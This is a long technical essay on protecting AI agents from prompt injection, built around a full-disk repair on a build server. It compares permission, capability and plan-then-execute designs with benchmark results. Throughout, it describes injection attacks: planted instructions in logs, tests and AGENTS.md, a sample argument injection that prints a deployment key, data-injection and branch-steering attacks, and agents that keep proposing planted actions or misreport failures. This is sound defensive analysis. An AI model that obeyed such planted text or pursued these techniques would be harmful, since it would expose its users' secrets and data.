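Destructive tools and tools that run code need a confirmation flag, but the assistant sets the flag itself. Remote.It expects well-behaved assistants to ask the user first. An assistant following a planted instruction may set the flag without asking, so the user's approval is guaranteed only if the program running the model asks for it separately.

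The list of tools that need the flag in Remote.It's *Tool Reference* also has gaps. Removing a public link to a service requires confirmation, but creating one doesn't. On ci-3, creating a lasting public link to the SSH service would be a worse mistake than removing one.

Remote.It has no action for clearing a disk. With `device:execute`, the assistant can upload its own script without confirmation, then run it on one device or on every device with a given tag. Running the script requires the confirmation flag and an account with permission to run scripts on those devices. With `device:connect`, the assistant can connect to ci-3's SSH service, and if it can also read a working SSH key, it can open a shell. The other tools restrict the assistant only while the user withholds both capabilities.

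### Binary Elements: every change is a proposal

Binary Elements makes a hub for companies that manage many computers. The hub is a gateway that sends requests to a small program on each machine. According to Binary Elements' *The AI can read. Only a person can write*, that program has a fixed set of tools with typed inputs, which it passes to the operating system as separate arguments, never as part of a shell command. Read-only tools run automatically. A tool that changes the machine first produces a proposal, with exact arguments and a reason, which a named person must approve.

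Only the machine's own configuration file can turn on the `run_shell` tool. This is a good safeguard because the hub enforces the approvals, so someone who broke into the hub could presumably skip them, but they still couldn't get a shell on a machine whose own file disables it.

Binary Elements' *BE AI* describes an automatic investigation that would suit ci-3. It can start when a disk passes 90% full, at most once every 30 minutes per machine. The assistant may make up to 15 tool calls in up to three minutes, and must then write a conclusion. The assistant might well report the problem before a build fails.

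Fixing a full disk is harder. The documentation's examples of changes are restarting a service, ending a process, setting health checks and running a command, and only running a command can delete files. With the shell off, the assistant could propose restarting the build service but might have no way to free any space.

Binary Elements' own sample proposal is a shell command that deletes backups more than 30 days old. The reason given is that they are the same 38 files as in an earlier listing. But the command searches again when it runs and deletes any backups that are old enough by then, which may include files that weren't in that listing.

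Saved scripts reintroduce the risk of command injection, which typed tools avoid. As Binary Elements' *Scripts* explains, the hub pastes values into the script's text and leaves quoting to the script's author, so a folder name containing a semicolon could turn into a second command. One run can cover 50 machines, but the preview shows the text for only the first. A person has to start each run, and a machine with the shell off will not run it.

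### The ci-3 job as three actions

A team could write these actions for the full disk on ci-3:

| Action | Argument | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| `disk_report` | `area`: cache, releases or logs | returns sizes, never file contents |
| `prune_cache` | `min_age_days`: a whole number from 7 to 90 | deletes ordinary files in `/srv/build/cache`, doesn't follow links, asks a person first |
| `restart_service` | `name`: build | once an hour |

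The assistant would send this request:

```
{"action": "prune_cache", "min_age_days": 14}
```

It might instead try to delete the release archive:

```
{"action": "prune_cache", "path": "/srv/build/releases"}
```

The program on ci-3 rejects this because `prune_cache` has no argument called `path`. The location is written into the program, so the assistant can't change it. The assistant also can't print the deployment key, which would take one short command in a shell, because none of the three actions returns the contents of a file.

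Types also block commands hidden inside arguments. Suppose a planted instruction persuades the assistant to send `14; cat deploy.key` as the number of days. If a program pasted this into a shell command, the semicolon would start a second command that prints the key. Here the argument must be a whole number, so the request fails. Text arguments need more care. Passing them separately, as Binary Elements does, keeps a semicolon harmless, but many programs treat a name that starts with a hyphen as an option. Accepting only names from a short list avoids both problems.

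An approval request for `prune_cache` is also easier to read on a phone. Before asking, the program can run the same search without deleting anything and report how many files and gigabytes it would remove, so the model doesn't have to write the summary.

These protections depend on the program that carries out the actions. If the "build" account can edit the program's file, an outside contributor's test could rewrite it, so a different account should own the file. The program should also run under an account that can't read the deployment key, in case the program has a bug.

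### CapScope: a separate set of permissions for each sub-agent

Writing actions by hand suits a server with a few predictable jobs better than it suits programming, where each task involves different files. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, the restricted harness in the prompt-injection test described earlier, to work out the permissions for each task automatically.

CapScope has three forms of capability:

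- **Read** covers files under a given directory.
- **Write** covers creating and editing files under a given directory.
- **Exec** covers commands that begin with given words, such as `pytest`, a program that runs Python tests.

A capability is a pair (e, φ), where e is one of these three effects and φ is a test on arguments. It covers a tool call if the call has effect e and its arguments pass φ. Before testing a path, the harness resolves any links and any `..`, which means "the directory above". Otherwise `/srv/build/cache/../releases` would look like part of the cache. The harness also checks every part of a compound command. Exec checks only the beginning of each command, so permission for `pytest` allows any further arguments, whereas an OpenClaw entry can fix every argument.

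The permissions reach a sub-agent in three steps:

1. **Minting.** Before the harness opens any project file, a model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. Text that the assistant reads later can't raise the ceiling.
2. **Derivation.** An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, requests capabilities for each sub-agent. The harness grants only those that fit within the ceiling. A request for one file inside a permitted directory passes, and a request for the parent directory doesn't.
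3. **Invocation.** The harness checks every tool call against the capabilities of the agent that made it.

If D is the ceiling and R the set of requested capabilities, the sub-agent receives

{ r ∈ R : some d ∈ D has the same effect as r and permits everything r permits }

The split between sub-agents matters most when an attack looks like ordinary work. Bouras and colleagues give the example of a planted test that prints an official-looking notice. The notice claims that a signing key has changed and that the assistant must put the new key, which is really the attacker's, into a source file. Even a policy written for this task must allow the edit, because the repair involves changing source files. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that runs the tests and reads the notice has no Write capability, and only a different sub-agent can edit the source.

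#### What the experiment compared

Each run had four agents: an orchestrator, a runner for the tests, a patcher for the code and a verifier. The researchers kept this arrangement the same and changed only the permissions. They used five small repairs and placed the planted instruction in five places: the README, an instruction file called AGENTS.md, a skill file (a stored set of instructions for the assistant), a comment in the code, and the test output. With four kinds of permissions and three trials of each combination, that makes

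4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs

| Permissions | Planted action ran | Repairs finished | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The third row is the most useful comparison. A policy tailored to the task still let the planted action through in 44% of runs, because all four agents shared the policy. CapScope let the action through in 4% of runs and finished just as many repairs.

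All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md, a file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues found two causes. Some grants were wider than the job needed, and sometimes the planted text influenced how the orchestrator described a subtask, which led the harness to grant what the attacker wanted. The harness can only enforce the grants it has made, so letting untrusted text reach the orchestrator is risky.

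CapScope's main drawback was the time it added. The median run took 208 seconds, but the mean was much higher because five runs hit the 15-minute limit. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the planted action, it did so repeatedly despite the refusals. A person could have stopped such a run at the first refusal, but nobody was available to approve or reject actions in this experiment.

Only two of the seven unfinished repairs failed because the ceiling lacked a permission they needed. In two others, the runner found the right edit, but the workflow never passed it to the patcher. The remaining three had working fixes but ran out of time.

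#### What it leaves open

CapScope doesn't keep files secret. Through the command tool, an agent can always run commands that search or list files, such as `grep` and `find`, even outside the directories in its Read capabilities. On ci-3, an agent could use `grep` to print the deployment key, unless the Linux account or a sandbox prevented it. CapScope also doesn't limit what the project's tests do once `pytest` starts. Bouras and colleagues recommend a sandbox for both problems.

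The initial prediction uses file names, some of which an outside contributor may have chosen. The experiment didn't test instructions hidden in file names. It also didn't test large rewrites or long tasks, where the model would have to predict far more from the request alone.

To handle the full disk, a team could give one sub-agent the build logs and another the `prune_cache` action. An instruction planted in a log would then reach a sub-agent that can't delete anything. It could still affect that sub-agent's report, so the second sub-agent should receive the names and sizes of disk areas, not free text.

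### Progent: rules that can change during a task

An assistant sometimes can't tell what a task requires until it starts work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to do whatever is on the to-do list in a colleague's email. The assistant has to read the email to learn that it must also summarize other messages and post to Slack.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule fails. A model writes the first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the assistant learns more. The system can't simply accept these changes, because the assistant may have just read an attacker's text.

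It therefore checks whether a proposed policy permits anything new. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change takes effect at once if it allows nothing that the current policy forbids. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical statement true, compares the two policies. Suppose the current policy allows `prune_cache` with `min_age_days` of at least 14. Raising the minimum to 30 takes effect at once, because every number that is at least 30 is also at least 14. Lowering it to 7 needs approval, because the new policy would allow 10 and the current one doesn't. The solver's answer doesn't depend on why the model proposed the change.

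Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The assistants completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

These tests automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user, so most of the protection must have come from the rules themselves. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so the interruptions would be tolerable if real work resembles the test.

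The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instructions in only 6.8% of cases without Progent, and in 0.5% with it. A team whose model already resists prompt injection well will therefore probably see a smaller absolute improvement than the main tests showed.

Many of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. The model that wrote the rules allowed them because they seemed relevant. Teams defining named actions should therefore avoid near-duplicates, such as `clean_cache` and `clear_cache` with different effects.

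*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that an attacker's text could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver's check prevents this only if someone reviews the requests for more permissions instead of letting them be approved automatically. The paper also notes that manual rules are easy to get wrong, which is true of the table of actions for ci-3 as well.

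### The Agent Access Model: permissions that only shrink

In the Agent Access Model, a Cloudflare design by Silverlock, a bookkeeping assistant loses access to the support desk after it fetches a confidential report.

The harness withholds the report from the model until every component that enforces the limits has confirmed the new limits. If any component doesn't respond, the model never gets the report. Without this wait, a second request already under way could send the data out through a connection that was about to close.

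The assistant can still post its result to the finance team, but through a very narrow action. A separate program stores the result in a fixed format, with a status and totals but no free text, and the assistant supplies only the stored result's identifier. Even if the assistant tries to follow an instruction to include the full account history, the format has no field for it.

A person can't restore the lost permissions either. Someone has to authorize a new task, which starts in a fresh environment. This makes Silverlock's design the strictest of the three:

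| | CapScope | Progent | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the limits | a model, before reading any file contents | a model, before and during the task | a person, in a template |
| Can they expand during the task? | only if a person approves | with approval, which can be automatic | no |
| Do they shrink during the task? | no, but each sub-agent starts with less | yes, when the model proposes it | yes, after events named in advance |
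| Evidence | 300 runs on small repairs | two benchmarks | a design without published tests |

Strict permissions can make repairs on ci-3 less convenient. A team might decide that reading a build log, which can contain a stranger's text, should end the assistant's right to delete anything. The assistant could then find the cause of the full disk but not fix it. The developer would have to start a second task that could delete cached files but not read logs. This is safer, and the team could set up both tasks once for a nightly job. For a one-off repair, though, the developer may well log in and do it herself.

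Silverlock admits that broad rules will block harmless work too. His design records what each task uses and what the harness blocks, so that someone can improve the template. This evidence needs human judgment, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission unused for months may be there for a rare emergency.

### A permitted action can serve the wrong person

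Restricting which tools an assistant can use doesn't control how it uses them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three frameworks for building assistants. All of them let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checked whether the values in a particular call were permitted. An assistant with a refund tool could therefore send a correctly formatted refund to the wrong account, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

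Mellafe Zuvic recommends checking each call's values against lists that an operator maintains and no model can influence. The actions for ci-3 already do this, since `restart_service` accepts only one name. A `restart_service` that accepted any text would still be a named action, but it would provide much weaker protection.

Checking values doesn't prevent every harmful call. For example, a contributor's test might print a line saying that the assistant should restart the build service, and the assistant might do so in the middle of a colleague's release. The action and its argument are both on the list of permitted calls, and the developer could have made the same request an hour earlier for good reasons. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks of this kind, because the harmful call is one that the task needs.

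An assistant that several people share may also reveal information to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Silverlock imagines one that works for Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If the assistant has used the figures to summarize a discussion for Alice, it may leak them when Bob asks a question. Silverlock isn't comfortable claiming that anyone can solve this end to end today. A team can run a separate assistant for each person, or limit a shared one to information everyone may see, but either choice makes the assistant less useful.

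The limits on ci-3 should keep the harm from the worst permitted call tolerable. With an hourly limit on restarts, repeated requests lose one build instead of disrupting work indefinitely. If only cache files at least seven days old can be deleted, the next builds run more slowly, but nobody loses work. A call that could do something the team can't undo should require approval from a person who can see the reason for it, or it shouldn't be available as an action.

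### Repairs that nobody foresaw

The other, more practical objection is that a set of named actions covers only the faults its designers expected. Suppose `disk_report` finds little in the cache, the releases or the logs on ci-3, yet the disk is full. A common cause is a deleted file that a running program still has open. Linux removes the file's name but can't reuse the space until the program closes the file. Here, a monitoring program has a huge deleted log open. Restarting that program would free the space, but `restart_service` accepts only the build service.

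The assistant is now stuck and every build is failing, but one shell command would fix the problem. Many administrators would enable the shell, and some would forget to disable it afterward.

Software makers have faced the same pressure. Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL* describes a server for read-only administration of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's version of Linux. Red Hat has since added an option that lets the model write its own scripts. Red Hat's *Guarded Command Execution* says this "greatly increases the functionality", because the model can use everything it knows about Linux to diagnose and even fix problems, but warns that it also increases the risk of prompt injection.

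The option is off by default. According to Red Hat's *Script Execution*, the assistant must first submit each script with a description of what it does. A second model, called the gatekeeper, checks the script, and the server returns a token that the assistant needs to run it. Scripts that change the system also need the user's confirmation. This is much better than an open shell, but, as in OpenClaw's auto mode, a model decides which scripts pass.

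Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a compromise between fixed tools and a real shell. Its *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* describes an imitation shell in which the assistant can combine commands, write loops and search text. Datadog's engineers rewrote every command so that none can change a file or start another program on the machine. For example, `find` has no option to delete files. `awk` can't run other programs, which avoids the problem that led OpenClaw to exclude the ordinary `awk` from its simple filters.

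Datadog's shell could probably identify the trouble on ci-3. It includes `df`, which reports free space on the whole disk, `du`, which adds up the sizes of files, and `lsof`, which can list deleted files that are still open. If `df` shows much more space in use than `du` can account for, that suggests deleted files are still taking up space. Reading files can still leak secrets, so Datadog limits the assistant to certain directories, and the customer can shorten that list.

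The assistant still couldn't restart the monitoring program, but the developer would know what to do, and finding that out is most of the work of fixing an unfamiliar fault. She could restart the program herself or approve the exact restart command once. If the fault happened again, the team could add the program to the names that `restart_service` accepts.

Letting the assistant read widely but change little seems the most sensible arrangement for a live server. The assistant can still investigate problems that nobody predicted, while any unexpected change has to wait for a person. A team that needs the shell more often could make shell access expire, so that permission granted during an emergency doesn't remain long afterwards.

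How much the restrictions reduce an assistant's usefulness in general is still uncertain. CapScope and Progent finished almost as many tasks as unrestricted assistants, but their tests used small repairs or a fixed set of tools that covered every task, so they couldn't measure what happens when the necessary tool doesn't exist. Administrators regularly face that situation, and a team can estimate the effect on its own work by counting how many of its last twenty incidents its named actions would have fixed.

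## Plans made and approved before execution

With a shell or a set of named actions, the assistant usually chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. If it reads a build log before deciding what to delete, text that a stranger put in the log can influence the decision. In some designs, a planner, usually a model, turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the assistant reads anything a stranger could have written. A separate executor then carries out the steps. Text in the log can still change the data a step works on, but it can't add a step.

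### Plan-then-execute

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this arrangement plan-then-execute. The assistant commits to a fixed list of tool calls in response to the user's request. It may see the results of those calls, but they can't influence which actions it takes. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, and the plan has two calls:

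```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

Suppose the approved plan is to read a user's calendar and email its contents to the user's boss. The plan fixes the boss's address, and the assistant writes the message after reading the calendar. Someone who plants an instruction in a calendar entry can't make the assistant send a second email or change the recipient, but they can control what the email says.

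The protection comes from what the planner sees:

plan = planner(user's request, tool descriptions)

The calendar doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so nothing in it can affect the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) adds that the plan must not change once execution begins. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses an isolated planner in another way, which suits existing assistants. The assistant reads and acts as usual, but a program compares each action it attempts with the planner's list.

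The pattern doesn't require a person's approval, but the pause between planning and execution is a good time to ask for it. A developer who reads five steps together can judge their order, which she can't do when five separate requests arrive on her phone. However, she approves the plan before anyone has looked at the machine.

### Azure SRE Agent investigates first

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's assistant for looking after servers and other resources in Azure, its cloud service. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) The agent reads information first, then proposes a change before making it. Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* gives the order as detect, investigate, explain, propose, approve, execute and verify.

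The agent can read logs, metrics and configurations in the resource groups (named collections of servers, databases and similar resources) that a team assigns to it, according to Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that the agent chooses an action based on what it found, so the same symptom might lead to a restart one day and extra capacity the next. The agent can use any command in Azure's command-line program. This flexibility helps with unfamiliar faults, but a planted log line could also influence the action it proposes.

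Whether a person sees the proposal in time depends on the run mode. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two:

- In **Review** mode, the agent shows the proposed action with buttons to approve or deny it. A proposal to restart an app, for example, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Only the agent's administrators can approve.
- In **Autonomous** mode, the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards.

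Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send an email or post to Microsoft Teams without asking, unless the team sets a separate rule for that tool. A misled agent in Review mode might therefore email somebody a server's logs even if it couldn't restart the server.

The defaults are also confusing. A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which defaults to Autonomous. An administrator who sees "Review" on the settings page could easily think that every change needs her approval. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so response plans should default to it too.

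The agent normally acts under a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for it, so nobody has to store a password. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two permission levels. Reader is mainly for diagnosis, while Privileged lets the agent change resources of the types found in its resource groups. Even Reader lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, which contains the resource groups.

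When the managed identity lacks a permission, the agent asks to use an administrator's permissions temporarily. The button is then labeled "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action". If the administrator agrees, the agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials. Even in Autonomous mode, a Reader-level agent has to ask before it restarts a service.

The administrator should check which button she is pressing, because her own rights are probably much broader than the repair needs. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses her authorization for every operation in that task, so authorizing one command can also let the agent use her rights for commands she hasn't seen. For a frequent repair, giving the managed identity one narrow extra role would be safer.

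According to Microsoft, a team can also upload its own troubleshooting guide, which the agent turns into an execution plan. This is closer to plan-then-execute because the team wrote the guide before the incident, so it contains no text that an attacker planted in the logs.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL is a research system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, had proposed an earlier design with two models, on which CaMeL builds. It has four parts:

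- **The planner** is a model that sees the user's request but none of the material the tools return. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- **The quarantined model** reads untrusted text and has no tools. It returns a value of the kind the program asked for, such as an email address.
- **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from.
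- **The policy check** compares a tool call's arguments, and their origins, with rules that somebody has written for that tool.

Willison's earlier design had the two models but didn't track where data came from, which left it open to attack. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return his own address instead. The plan is correct and runs as written, but the document goes to the attacker. In CaMeL, the interpreter records that the address came from the notes. If the user doesn't already trust that address, the system can prompt her for approval before sending.

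Here is how a planner might write part of the ci-3 job:

```
log  = read_log("build.log")
area = ask_quarantined("Which area filled the disk?", log,
                       choices=["cache", "releases", "logs"])
move_old_files(area=area, min_age_days=14)
```

In simplified form, if src(v) is the set of sources behind a value v, a value computed from others inherits all of their sources:

src(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = src(x₁) ∪ … ∪ src(xₙ)

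The number 14 comes from the planner alone. The value of `area` comes from the planner's question and the build log, so src(area) includes the log. A policy could let `move_old_files` run without asking only if the log is not among the sources of `area`. Here the developer would get a question. (Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities. They are attached to data, unlike the grants that this term usually means.)

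### What the protection costs

Debenedetti and colleagues claimed in 2025 that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks also used to test Progent, but they didn't claim to have solved prompt injection. Users still have to write and maintain the policies, and people who are asked for approval too often start approving everything.

CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output.

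Later tests confirm that CaMeL is hard to attack, but it fails many ordinary tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. Progent completed 59 and let 24 attacks through. The rerun needed an adapter to connect CaMeL to the test, and the adapter may have caused some of these failures. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its policy checks on, about half as many as with them off.

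Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL's fixed plan without its policies on five models, some of them recent. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Better planners apparently cope better with writing the program before they see any data.

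CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Most of the successful attacks on unprotected assistants were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. But the test used attacks written in advance, so it doesn't show that a team with a recent model can do without a fixed plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every leading model in a large trial.

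The remaining 0.2% shows a weakness in systems with several agents. In one demonstration, an orchestrator fetched job applicants' details from a database and put a summary into its message to a notification agent. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending the data separately from the instructions, after which no attack succeeded.

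*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. A planner given the disguised prompt from Anthropic's internal exercise might write the credential theft into the plan.

### The full disk as a five-step plan

For ci-3, the team could write a plan that moves old cache files to a spare disk instead of deleting them:

| Step | Precondition | How to undo it |
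|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the cache and the spare disk | the machine is ci-3 | nothing to undo |
| 2. Pause the queue of new builds | no build or release is under way | reopen the queue |
| 3. Move cache files older than 14 days to the spare disk | at least 50 GB of files are that old, and the spare disk has room | move them back |
| 4. Restart the build service and rebuild the last version that passed | step 3 freed at least 50 GB | not possible |
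| 5. Reopen the queue | the rebuild passed | pause it again |

The developer approves the whole plan once. The executor can be an ordinary program because no step requires a model to make a decision. A scheduled task empties the folder on the spare disk a week later, which gives the team time to notice a mistake.

The plan also needs a stop rule. The executor stops if a precondition is false, a step fails, or a step takes longer than ten minutes. It doesn't look for another way to finish. At PocketOS, this rule would have ended the run as soon as the credential didn't match.

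After stopping, the executor rolls back the steps in reverse order. If step 3 fails, it moves the files back and then reopens the queue. Step 3 may fail halfway through, so the executor should record each file's name and location before moving it. The rollback needs this record to put the right files back.

Rollback moves the files back, which fills ci-3's disk again, and it can't reverse the restart. If the service doesn't come back after step 4, rollback might only make the fault harder to find, so it would be better to leave everything in place and call the developer. This should be in the plan before she approves it.

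A program should check the preconditions immediately before each step, because hours may pass before the developer approves the plan. The team should write the preconditions into each named action rather than leave them to the planner. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on planning problems that took 2 to 30 actions. In most cases the models ignored preconditions and didn't reach the goal. When they could inspect the current state before acting, they often didn't. The paper recommends separate software that blocks any action whose preconditions aren't met.

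### A planted line and a harmful argument

If the build log contains the planted request to upload the deployment key, the request has no effect because the five-step plan doesn't include reading the log.

To handle a disk filled by something other than the cache, the team could add the quarantined model from the CaMeL example to the plan. The model would read the log and choose the cache, the releases or the logs, and steps 3 and 4 would then apply to the chosen area. The planted line may well fool the model, but the model has no tools and can return only one of three words, so the deployment key stays where it is.

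The attacker can still influence which word the model returns, and so supply one of the plan's arguments without adding a step. He plants a different line reporting that old releases have filled the disk, and the model returns "releases". The executor pauses the queue, moves the old releases to the spare disk, restarts the service and reopens the queue. Every precondition is true and the rebuild passes. A week later, the scheduled task deletes the company's only copy of those releases.

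Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar attack on an assistant whose plan allows only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to pay Joe back for flowers. The assistant looks up the price on a web page that an attacker has altered. A policy that checks only the recipient lets the assistant pay Joe far too much.

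In tests reported in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that corrupted data succeeded 40.7% of the time against plan-then-execute and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL.

The simplest remedy on ci-3 is to write "cache" into the plan, though the plan then handles only that case. If the area has to come from the log, a policy like CaMeL's can require the developer's approval. She would then see that the assistant was about to move releases because of a log entry, and could refuse.

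Tracking where values came from can miss a further case. The planner might write this:

```
if area == "releases":
    move_old_files(area="releases", min_age_days=14)
```

The argument is now a constant that the trusted planner wrote, but the log still determines whether the line runs. A program that tracks only the argument's origin would allow the line to run, so it must also count the condition as a source. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on an assistant that operates a web browser. The assistant's plan included dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, which could send the assistant to an attacker's site. A planner should therefore include a branch only if its result would be tolerable when an attacker chooses it.

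### When a step fails

A fixed plan can't adapt to surprises. Xiang and colleagues imagine an assistant that has to plot last week's sales but can repeat the same failing request forever because the web address in its plan no longer exists. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each test failure determines what to look at next. Xiang and colleagues also note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so good results there don't prove that fixed plans suit real work. On the more changeable tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defense tested than with no defense.

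Suppose step 3 on ci-3 fails because the spare disk is full. The team has several ways to continue.

The original plan could include a branch that names a second spare disk. This keeps the protection, but somebody has to foresee each failure. Foerster and colleagues had a planner write such branches for whole desktop tasks before it saw the screen. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, but the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that look at the screen as they work.

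The assistant could read the error message, revise its plan and carry on without asking anyone. This is the most convenient option, but it lets text that the assistant reads during the task change which actions it takes, which the fixed plan prevented. An error message often includes the name of the file that the program couldn't move, and an outside contributor may have chosen a name that reads like an instruction. The plan would no longer limit the damage if the assistant followed that instruction, although the named actions and the account's permissions still would.

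*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, under certain conditions, a system is protected if it permanently withdraws the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the assistant reads untrusted text. The proof doesn't cover untrusted planners, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that replans based on untrusted text.

**Replanning from a fixed list of failure reasons.** In *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a step picks a reason from a list that the designers fixed beforehand. The planner receives only that reason, not anything the agent wrote, and can change the unfinished steps only through a set of permitted repairs. A program then checks the new plan against the original policies. On ci-3, the executor might report "no room at destination" without any file names.

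In tests with two versions of GPT-5.6, Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks on replanning, while Magentic-One, which lacks such defenses, blocked 35.0% and 47.8%. Kaer completed about 65% of ordinary tasks with either model, so it can still recover from many failures despite the restricted reports. However, Mallick and colleagues wrote the test themselves. An agent can also still lie about why a step failed or claim that it succeeded. Adding a model to check each step's output raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8%.

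For a single server, the simplest option is to stop and send the developer a revised plan for approval. The request should show which steps the executor completed or undid, why it stopped, and what changed in the plan. Her earlier approval must not carry over, because she approved a particular sequence of steps, not any action the assistant might take to free space.

Removing an action from a plan can make the remaining actions unsafe, so a plan with fewer actions should not skip this approval automatically. Progent skips approval when a new policy only narrows the old one, which works for permissions but not for sequences of actions. If the assistant drops step 2, it moves files while builds are using them. If it drops the rebuild from step 4, the queue reopens with no evidence that the service works. Apart from stopping, any change to the remaining steps needs the developer's approval or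 a check that takes their order into account.

If plans for ci-3 fail often, the team is probably asking the planner to decide too early. The assistant could first investigate with read-only tools and return only sizes and fixed categories. A fresh planner that hasn't read the logs could then write the repair plan from those findings, and the developer would approve it knowing what had filled the disk.

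## Experiments on whether approval governs the action

Many of the designs described so far leave the riskiest decisions to a person. Her approval controls the assistant only if she reviews the request, her decision reaches the program that carries out the action, and no important action can bypass the approval step. Researchers tested all three conditions in 2026 and found failures in each.

### Does the person review the request?

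By default, Claude Code originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%, which the company takes as a sign that many people click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users read what they approve. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more suggestive. Users who reject a plan may simply dislike the approach, but they have probably read it.

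Anthropic also tested this directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so a developer on her own server might be more careful. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't by themselves explain why the testers got worse. The result also comes from Anthropic, which published it to explain why it was replacing these prompts.

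Survey results are similar. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the assistant's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving assistants were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used assistants.

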